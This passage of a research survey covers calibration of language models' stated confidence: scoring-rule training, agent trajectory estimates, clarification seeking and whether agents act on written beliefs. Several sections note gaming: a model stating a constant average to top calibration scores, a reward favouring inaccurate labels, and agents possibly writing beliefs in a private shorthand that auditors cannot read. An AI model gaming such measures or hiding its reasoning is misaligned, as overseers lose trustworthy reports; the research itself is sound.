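The organisers' choice of questions exaggerates overconfidence, at least for older models. They kept only questions that several frontier models had failed, or on which the models had done no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. If a benchmark keeps only those 200, the model will have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on it. Newer models were not used to select the questions, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes. Errors in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence, because some confident, correct answers are marked wrong. The Wikipedia article cites an independent estimate that around 30% of the chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect, which the benchmark's team partly replicated.

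The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the benchmark, uses miscalibration on it as one of six tests in a safety ranking of frontier models, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. A model could do well on that test by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. The ranking doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't show whether a model with a low calibration error tends to state higher confidence when its answers are right.

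### Training with a scoring rule

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make overconfidence worse. Developers often train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and claiming to be certain doesn't reduce the model's reward.

Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence, using the squared error from the Brier score:

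$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true probability. With p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a confidence of 0.6 and 0.33 for a confidence of 0.9, the same as the Brier scores in the earlier table. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

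A model trained with only this penalty could avoid it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The reward for right answers prevents this. When the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a real attempt. Logarithmic scoring also favours honest confidence, but its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. With the squared penalty, the 50% answer earns 0.25 on average.

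Damani and colleagues used their method, RLCR, to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on two paragraphs mixed in with others. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and trivia.

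| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets AUROC | Other sets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after training for right answers only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability of that model's answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe on that model | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
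| Stated, after RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for right answers got 63.0% of the HotpotQA questions right. It would have had the same ECE (0.37) and AUROC (0.50) if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Most of that gain came from lower confidence overall. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that stated 62% on every question would score about 0.24. The rest came from better discrimination between right and wrong answers, which rose from chance to a moderate level. RLCR has a larger advantage on unfamiliar questions, where its AUROC barely fell while the classifier's dropped to 0.58. Even on those questions, an ECE of 0.21 means stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

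The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip its written analysis of its own uncertainty. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also added up the model's confidence in different answers to the same question. After RLCR, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on unfamiliar questions. The model could therefore still be confident in contradictory answers, though less so than the model trained only for right answers.

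### When a model almost never states low confidence

A scoring rule can teach a model to state a particular confidence level only if the model sometimes states it already. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per maths question from three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of each model's stated confidences were below 50%, and most were high even when the answers were wrong.

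They show why this slows learning. If the model states confidence value i with probability πᵢ, training pushes the model's preference for that value by

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where uᵢ is the expected score for stating the value and J is the average score across all values. A model that states 30% once in a thousand answers gets almost no push towards 30%, even on questions where that would be the best number to state.

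When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, expected calibration error (ECE) fell during training, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. They conclude that the model merely shifted between a few confidence values it used often, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. Confidence also responded weakly to difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of maths problems, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

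Their solution is to fine-tune the model on a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers have a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones a target of 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. They then train on equal numbers of answers for each target, so that the model also practises stating low and middling values.

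| Qwen3-8B | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Other subjects AUROC | Other subjects ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

RLCR looks better in these averages, which cover eight sets of maths questions and eight sets on other subjects, than in the training curves. AUROC on maths rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 with RLCR alone, so the model got somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the table still supports the claim that a wider range of starting confidences helps, and Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with four other training methods.

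Outside maths, fine-tuning alone cut calibration error (ECE) from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The confidences moved closer to the model's average accuracy but became a worse guide to which answers were right, so a better calibration score can be misleading.

The scale a model uses to state its confidence also matters. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR to state "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a percentage. Words may be easier for people to read, but they distinguished right from wrong maths answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.82 for percentages. On other subjects, words were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.24 compared with 0.33.

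### An existing estimate or a new predictor?

Training with a scoring rule could improve a model's stated confidence by teaching it to report an estimate it already has of whether its answer is right. It could also build a new predictor that learns which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. The reward is the same in both cases, so the model's scores alone don't show which one happened.

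Some of Damani and colleagues' results suggest that, even before calibration training, a model has useful information about whether its answers are right. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), but the token probabilities of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72. RLCR raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.69, slightly below that of the token probabilities. In maths, token probabilities were almost useless (0.52), but a linear probe on the model's final layer scored 0.65, compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

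But the probe scored only 0.55 on HotpotQA. RLCR may have added information there that the original model lacked, or the original model may have had the information in earlier layers or in a form that a linear probe can't read. RLCR's better performance on unfamiliar questions is also hard to interpret, because Damani and colleagues give three possible reasons for it: the model uses the same internal representations to answer and to judge its answer, it reasons about its uncertainty in writing, and it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves.

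Two studies of Gemma 3 27B examined the model's internals. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used probes on the model's activations at the last token before it answered multiple-choice questions. The activations predicted the confidence the model later stated with an R² of 0.39, and a separate, calibrated measure of its confidence with an R² of 0.58. Each measure alone explained only about 12 or 13% of the variation in the other, and adding one to the activations barely improved the prediction of the other.

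The study concludes that the model has one rich internal representation of confidence and that the two measures each capture part of it. This is plausible, but two unrelated predictors could produce the same result by drawing on other information in the activations, such as the subject of the question and how unusual its wording is. The probes also left 61% of the variation in stated confidence unexplained.

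*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) intervened in the model by corrupting its activations for the answer, which changed the stated confidence, and then restoring the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring them just after the answer brought back part of the original confidence, but restoring them one position later had almost no effect. Restoring them where the model writes its confidence brought back nearly all of it. The model therefore seems to store information relevant to its confidence soon after it answers and use it when it writes the number. The paper describes this as one of several overlapping mechanisms.

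This experiment is evidence that the model's stated confidence depends on an earlier internal state, and it is better evidence than a probe can give. But that state comes after the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that it influenced which answer the model chose. It also doesn't show that the state is an accurate estimate of whether the answer is right.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat calibration as a kind of self-description, in which a model's account of itself should match its behaviour. A model can meet that standard by learning how often it is right on a type of question or by judging the evidence for each answer, but the difference matters when conditions change. Suppose a model has learned to state 60% on history questions because it usually gets 60% of them right. If a developer then gives it a faulty reference book, its accuracy may fall to 30% while its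 confidence stays at 60%. A model that judged the evidence for each answer might notice the contradictions. Agents that work through many steps constantly meet such changes, because each action alters the evidence for the next.

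## Does stated confidence hold up when an agent works through many steps?

An agent that repairs software or tidies a simulated kitchen may take dozens of actions, and its user mostly wants to know whether the whole job will succeed. Accurate confidence in each action is not enough to predict this, because the chance of success also depends on whether the agent's mistakes tend to cluster in the same attempts or are spread across different ones.

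### From single steps to the whole task

Suppose an agent states 95% confidence at every step of a 20-step job, each step succeeds in 95% of attempts, and one failed step ruins the job. The agent is perfectly calibrated about its steps, but the job's success rate depends on how the failures overlap. If the failures are independent, the job succeeds 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. If all the failures fall in the same 5% of attempts, it succeeds 95% of the time. If each step fails in a different 5% of attempts, every attempt contains exactly one failure and the job never succeeds.

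Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, therefore separate the calibration of steps from the calibration of trajectories. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both succeed is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, d_1 d_2$$

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, and d₁ and d₂ are the standard deviations of those outcomes (for a step with success probability p, the square root of p − p²). With two steps at 95%, the correlation can only move the result between 90% and 95%. Each further step lowers the bottom of this range by another five points, until at 20 steps it reaches zero.

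Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step gives the right answer if each number is the probability that the step succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. But an agent at step 12 often can't tell whether step 4 went wrong, so the confidence it states may not be that probability. Agents can also recover from a failed step, for instance by repeating a search, and still complete the job. Lin and colleagues consider counting a step as successful whenever the agent could still complete the job after it. Multiplication then works by definition, but nobody can observe this kind of success while the agent is working, and estimating it brings back the original problem.

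It is simpler to ask for the probability that the whole job will succeed, and several groups have tested how good the answers are.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested three frontier models of the time, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's tasks require changing about 107 lines across four files on average. After a model attempted a task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. This agent could read files but not run code or tests.

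This agent gave estimates before, during and after the attempt. Beforehand, it saw the task and the project's files. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, it saw the steps so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished change to the code. Kaddour and colleagues also ran a version of the final check in which the prompt told the agent to look for bugs first. The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

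| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate is well above the actual success rate. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time and predicted 77% after the work. Its estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to mark some tasks as harder than others. All three models' estimates also scored worse than a forecast that gives every task the model's overall success rate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, predicting 35% every time would get a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), while the best of the model's own estimates in the table scored 0.31.

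For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary estimates made afterwards, even though the agent had less information. The differences are not statistically significant. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The agreement among the three models is suggestive, and Kaddour and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a neat-looking change to the code reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it thought the right setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. After seeing the finished code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

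Confidence mostly fell as the agents worked. The average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate. Confidence fell about as often in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed, so a drop was little use as a warning. With Claude Opus 4.5, it fell slightly further in the successful attempts. Only Gemini 3 Pro's estimates became better at separating successes from failures as the work went on, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

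Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered calibration error for every model, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also raised the cost of a check from $0.23 to $0.52. The instruction sometimes worked as intended. For example, a standard reviewer gave a small change to a library catalogue's code an 85% chance of success, but the code failed. A reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the change a 25% chance.

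For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates by 12 points on failed attempts and 11 points on successful ones, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling failures from successes. Recalibrating the standard estimates against past results worked much better, with a calibration error of 0.01. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 16 versus 8 for Claude Opus 4.5). We would expect this pattern if the models were really detecting bugs, but neither difference is statistically significant with 100 tasks.

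Asking several models doesn't help much either. Before work began, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed or fail for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### A comparison with a step counter

Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent make the estimates, whereas Lin and colleagues asked the working agent itself. They gave Qwen2.5-32B 300 questions from HotpotQA and allowed it up to six steps for each. At every step, the agent could search for articles or give its answer, and it stated its confidence in that action and the probability that its final answer would be right. The researchers compared this probability with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far, which they had fitted to the results of other runs.

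The stated probability had a calibration error of 0.125, against 0.046 for the step counter. It separated successful runs from failed ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.591 against 0.562. Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons that Lin and colleagues made, so the agent's own estimate had no clear advantage over counting steps.

The error also changed direction during the runs. The agent's average stated probability was 16.6 percentage points below the actual success rate at step 1 and 32.0 points above it at step 6. The success rate was 66% among all the runs but only 13% among the 15 runs that lasted six steps. These figures imply that the average stated probability barely changed, from about 49% to about 45%. Runs still searching at step 6 usually fail, and the agent did not lower its estimate enough to reflect this.

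Averaging all steps into a single score hides the shift from early caution to late overconfidence. When Lin and colleagues fitted one correction to all the steps together, the calibration error fell to 0.028, which looks almost perfect. But the correction shrank the early gaps between confidence and accuracy and barely changed the gaps late in a run, when a warning would matter most.

They repeated the test on the same questions with a frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then moved to ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which an agent can take up to 50 steps. A positive gap in the table means overconfidence.

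| Task and model | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | Calibration error, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.125 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 | 0.248 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.209 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.650 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but it was overconfident at every step and its calibration error was twice as large. The figure for late steps comes from only 13 observations. Gemini's stated confidence separated good runs from bad ones better than the step count, which did no better than chance here because the runs were so short and similar in length.

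On ALFWorld, the step counter predicted success much better than stated confidence did. For Qwen3.5-9B, its AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.533 for stated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293. The last is well below chance, so Llama tended to be more confident when it failed. Step count works well on this benchmark because successful runs finish early while failing ones continue towards the limit. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and had a 97% success rate, while the hardest took 46 steps and had a 14% success rate.

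Recalibration reduced the Llama agent's calibration error to less than 0.001, but only by replacing its stated confidence with what was effectively a constant, the average success rate. The resulting estimate was useless for telling successes from failures, yet it would have ranked above all the others on calibration alone.

### What happens at the first mistake

ALFWorld includes a planner that can find the shortest way to finish a task from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as a mistake if it made the remaining plan longer, so they could find where each run first went wrong. In runs with a mistake, the first one came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. At that step, the agents' average stated confidence in their action was 86% and 84%, respectively.

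In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to a position as good as the one it had lost. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with a mistake, and 8% of Llama's, succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents spent recovering. Another explanation is that mistakes are more common in tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

Across the benchmark, both agents were underconfident about individual steps but badly overconfident about the task as a whole. An auditor who checked only their confidence in individual steps would therefore wrongly conclude that they were too cautious about the whole task as well.

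In ALFWorld, mistakes tended to fall in the same runs. If Qwen3.5-9B's steps had been independent, it would have had a 49% chance of getting through 20 steps without a setback, but the actual figure was 62%. For 50 steps, the
figures were 14% and 27%. Multiplying the true success rates of the steps therefore made the agent look less reliable than it was.

Multiplying a model's stated confidence across steps can overstate the chance that every step is right. If a model states 90% confidence on each of four unrelated questions but is right only 70% of the time, multiplying gives a 66% chance that all four answers are right, when the true chance is about 24%. Lin and colleagues tested chains of four unrelated questions and found that calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for the chain. Overconfidence in the single answers accounted for about ten times as much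 of the error as dependence between them.

Lin and colleagues warn against generalising from these results to agents or stated confidence as a whole. They tested three open models and one frontier model, the last only on the short task. Stated confidence was more informative than the step counter in some setups but not in others, though the late overconfidence appeared in all four.

### Search tools and code tools

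The step counter doesn't record what the agent did at each step, but some actions affect confidence more than others. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs short programs and returns the result. For each tool, it tested three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: without the tool, with a prompt that offered the tool, and after training to use it. The table shows each version's average confidence in its answers to the questions that all three got wrong.

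| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With a prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model seems to treat relevant-looking text as support for its answer.

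The explanation is reasonable, but the subject could account for some of the difference, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics. A cleaner test would offer both tools for the same questions. The benefit of code was also modest, since a model that is 87% confident in its wrong answers is still badly overconfident.

### Deciding when to ask

An agent or its supervisor can't decide what to do from a probability of failure alone, even an accurate one. Lin and colleagues point out that two attempts can be equally likely to fail when one error would be easy to reverse, such as opening the wrong file, and the other would not, such as sending an email to the wrong person. The right response also depends on why the agent is uncertain. If a customer asks an agent to buy a shirt without giving a size, the agent needs to ask, because browsing more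 carefully won't reveal the size.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent state two numbers at each step. Action confidence is how sure the agent is that its next action helps, given its current understanding of the task. Request uncertainty ranges from 0 (the request is complete) to 1 (it lacks something essential). If request uncertainty reaches a set threshold, the program overrides the chosen action and asks the user for clarification.

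To test this, Matsnev altered an online shopping simulation and ALFWorld so that half the tasks lacked necessary details. He scored agents by F1, which combines the share of their questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks in which they asked. In ALFWorld, the two-number method scored 73% higher, averaged over five language models, than agents that stated a single confidence, and 36% higher than agents that also kept their past confidence and reasons in memory. It scored highest with all five models in the shopping simulation and with four of the five in ALFWorld.

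The extra number may not be the only cause of the gain. Only Matsnev's method had a rule that made the agent ask a question when the number was high, and its prompt also made the agent consider at every step whether the request was complete. Either could have helped without the agent judging its uncertainty any better. Separate numbers are still useful, because a reader can't tell from a single figure of 40% whether the task is hard or the instructions are vague.

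### Fitting a score to the whole run

Some researchers leave the agent's statements alone and predict success from a record of the run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use the probability that the language model gave to each token it wrote. From these they calculate 48 features of a finished run, including how the probabilities change from step to step, how unstable they are within a step, their values at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression then turns the features x into a score:

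$$C = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

The weights w and b come from past runs with known results, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. A reduced version of the method drops features that add little. The table compares this version with the agent's stated confidence and with a simpler method that rescales the average token probability of the last step.

| | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam ECE | Humanity's Last Exam AUROC |
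|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Last step, rescaled | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Features of the whole run | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

Calibration improves greatly, but rescaling the last step's confidence achieves much of that improvement on the first two sets of questions. The features of the whole run add more to discrimination there, with AUROC rising from 0.61 to 0.71 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error almost disappeared but AUROC barely moved, because the method had mostly learned how rarely the agent succeeds on that exam.

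Its behaviour on new tasks supports this reading. A version fitted to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam about as well as a version fitted to the exam itself (AUROC 0.645 and 0.644), so the signs of a struggling run carried over. But its calibration error on the exam was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for the version fitted to the exam, because the success rate it expected from MMLU-Pro did not carry over.

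Training the method on a mixture of tasks improved its calibration on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require planning and tools. A version trained on seven sets of questions had a calibration error of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA directly. However, the version trained on GAIA was better at distinguishing successes from failures (0.686 against 0.647).

An engineer can read the weights of such a simple model, and Zhang and colleagues found that the most important feature usually came from the first or last step. But the weights explain the score, not the agent's choices. The method also scores runs only after they end, so in this form it can't stop one that is going wrong. And it needs token probabilities, which Matsnev notes most commercial services do not provide.

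### Training on how the task turns out

Developers can instead train the agent to state its confidence more accurately. Damani and colleagues designed a reward for single answers that subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence, and Xuan and colleagues tried it on agents that search. With Qwen2.5-3B, calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%. Under this reward, right and wrong answers both earn nothing if the model states zero confidence. The agent therefore gains little by attempting an unlikely answer, since one with a 20% chance of being right earns only 0.04 on average.

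Xuan and colleagues changed the reward so that a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. Accuracy then rose slightly, to 46%, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70, but calibration error fell only to 0.30.

Both rewards apply to the confidence in a final answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict, at every step of an ALFWorld task, whether its attempt would succeed. The agent made six attempts at each task, and the basic reward applied the same squared penalty to the gap between its confidence at each step and the outcome of that attempt. Across four versions of the reward, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

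Hathidara points out that much of this improvement consisted of learning to expect failure. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

Discrimination also improved. Hathidara measured it over the first three steps, when the length of an attempt does not yet indicate whether it will succeed. AUROC over those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while training the agent only to write its confidence in the correct format had almost no effect. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

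An agent can rank its attempts correctly by recognising which tasks are hard or by detecting that a particular attempt is going badly. To separate the two, Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of task difficulty. On ALFWorld, the AUROC for this comparison over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable change. Hathidara had chosen this measure in advance as the main test, so by his own standard the training failed on ALFWorld. The agent had learned to predict which tasks it would fail, and could do so from its first step. In TextWorld, another text game, training raised the same-task AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the effect faded later in the episode.

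Calibration training might teach a model to judge its evidence or to remember how often it succeeds at each kind of question. On ALFWorld, the agent mainly relied on remembered success rates. Its confidence could help a supervisor decide which tasks to give the agent, but would probably not reveal that an attempt at a normally easy task had gone wrong.

### Is a fitted score the agent's own belief?

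An engineer deciding which runs to check can use whatever predicts failure best, even a step counter, which isn't a belief of the agent's. Zhang and colleagues' score is harder to classify because its inputs come from the agent's own network. But the method calculates the score after the last action, so it can't have influenced anything the agent did in that run. The score therefore doesn't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a language model must use a representation for it to count as a belief. Similarly, an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk may be more accurate than the driver's own estimate without being what the driver thinks.

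Part of the score plausibly comes from information that was already in the token probabilities, which the method only reads out, as a probe does. When Zhang and colleagues moved their method from one exam to another, the ranking of runs held up but the overall level of the scores did not. That suggests the ranking came from signals inside the run, while the level came from a record of past results that the agent may never have had.

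Xuan and colleagues distinguish training an agent, which improves the confidence it states, from adding an outside predictor, which does not. The confidence stated by Hathidara's agent is more plausibly its own, because the same network writes the number and chooses the actions. But the agent writes the number after choosing its action for that step, so the number cannot have guided that choice.

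A 30% chance of success also doesn't show which fact is in doubt, and someone who wants to correct the agent needs to know that. Agent-BRACE can provide this detail, for example by labeling the location of a key as uncertain and everything else as confirmed.

A score from outside the agent can still influence what the agent does next. Engineers can feed it back during a run and make the agent stop or ask for help when the score falls below some threshold, much as Matsnev's rule does with request uncertainty.

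## Do agents act on the beliefs they state?

Suppose an agent in a text adventure writes "the key is probably in the kitchen" and then walks to the kitchen. The written belief may have led to the move, or the agent may have gone there because the latest room description listed the kitchen as the only exit, or because keys were usually in kitchens in its training games. If the written belief didn't lead to the move, an auditor who corrected it would not change what the agent does next.

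The tiger agent acts on its stated belief because that belief is its policy's only input. A language model agent normally has its whole history in its context when it acts, and the belief it has just written is only a few more lines of text.

### Withholding the history

Researchers can hide the history from an agent when it chooses an action, so that what it has learned during the task can affect that choice only through its written belief. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) calls the same language model twice at every step. In the first call, the model reads the instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the result, and writes an updated belief. In the second, it reads only the instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action. The first prompt includes an instruction not to mention future actions, so that the belief describes the situation instead of just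 stating a decision.

Lidayan and colleagues tested three models on five tasks, including the word game Wordle and a simulated customer service desk. Success rates fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the same models acting on the full history. The written beliefs often showed why. For example, a model might wrongly assume that a secret code could not contain repeated characters, or "remember" something that had never happened. It could then copy the error from one belief to the next and waste several turns before a contradictory result exposed it.

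These failures hurt performance, but they are good evidence that the agents acted on what they had written. In another version, the models wrote beliefs but also kept the full history, and they often worked out the situation from scratch when choosing an action. If an agent could also see the history, a log that shows a belief followed by a matching action is therefore only weak evidence that the agent acted on the belief.

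Training can recover much of the lost performance. In the game Combination Lock, the agent guesses a three-character code, and a program can calculate exactly which characters remain possible at each position. Lidayan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models an extra reward whenever their written beliefs matched this calculation. The table shows the average number of wrong guesses.

| Training | 7B model | 14B model |
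|---|---|---|
| Acts on the full history | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Acts on a written belief, rewarded for success only | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Acts on a written belief, also rewarded for its accuracy | 9.0 | 8.3 |

More accurate beliefs led to better guesses, as we would expect if the agent was using them.

Hiding the history controls what information the acting model receives, but not how it interprets or uses that information. A model could open every Wordle game with the same word regardless of its stated belief. Training could also lead it to write beliefs in a private shorthand. For a programming task, Lidayan and colleagues had no exact calculation to compare beliefs with, so they rewarded beliefs from which the same model could reconstruct the latest observation. A code that only the model could decode would earn that reward as easily as plain English. They found no sign of such a code, and the beliefs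 they inspected were readable, but the reward doesn't require beliefs to stay readable.

### What Agent-BRACE rewards

Agent-BRACE, whose written claims carry labels from "confirmed" to "unknown", rewards its two models differently. The acting model earns a reward only for winning the game. Singh and colleagues train the belief model with a more complicated reward:

$$R = r_{\text{format}} \times \tfrac{1}{4}\big(r_{\text{tracking}} + r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{success}}\big)$$

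- Tracking is the share of new facts in the latest observation that the belief includes, multiplied by the share of its claims that the observation has not made out of date. A belief that records three of four new facts and has one outdated claim in ten scores 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675.
- Correctness is the share of claims that are true and have a suitable label. A true claim with an unsuitable label counts as half.
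- Diversity measures how evenly the claims are spread across the seven labels.
- Success is a bonus for beliefs in games that the agent goes on to win.
- Format is a check on the layout, and a belief that fails it earns nothing.

The diversity term is meant to stop the model from giving every claim the same label, but it can reward inaccurate labels. Suppose an agent has seen ten facts for itself and correctly marks them all "confirmed". It scores 1 for correctness and 0 for diversity. If it changes three labels to "probable", "possible" and "unknown", correctness falls to 0.85 but diversity rises to 0.48, so the total reward goes up.

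### Does the acting model use the labels?

Singh and colleagues trained Agent-BRACE on one kind of text adventure, Quest, for at most 15 steps per game. They then tested it on new Quest games and two other kinds, a treasure hunt in a maze and a cooking game, for up to 100 steps per game. The table gives the average success rate over all three kinds of game for two model sizes.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
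|---|---|---|
| Trained to act on the full history, no written belief | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Two labels instead of seven | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Belief model rewarded only for success | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| Belief model not trained with the acting model | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Untrained model that writes plain summaries | 39.4 | 45.3 |

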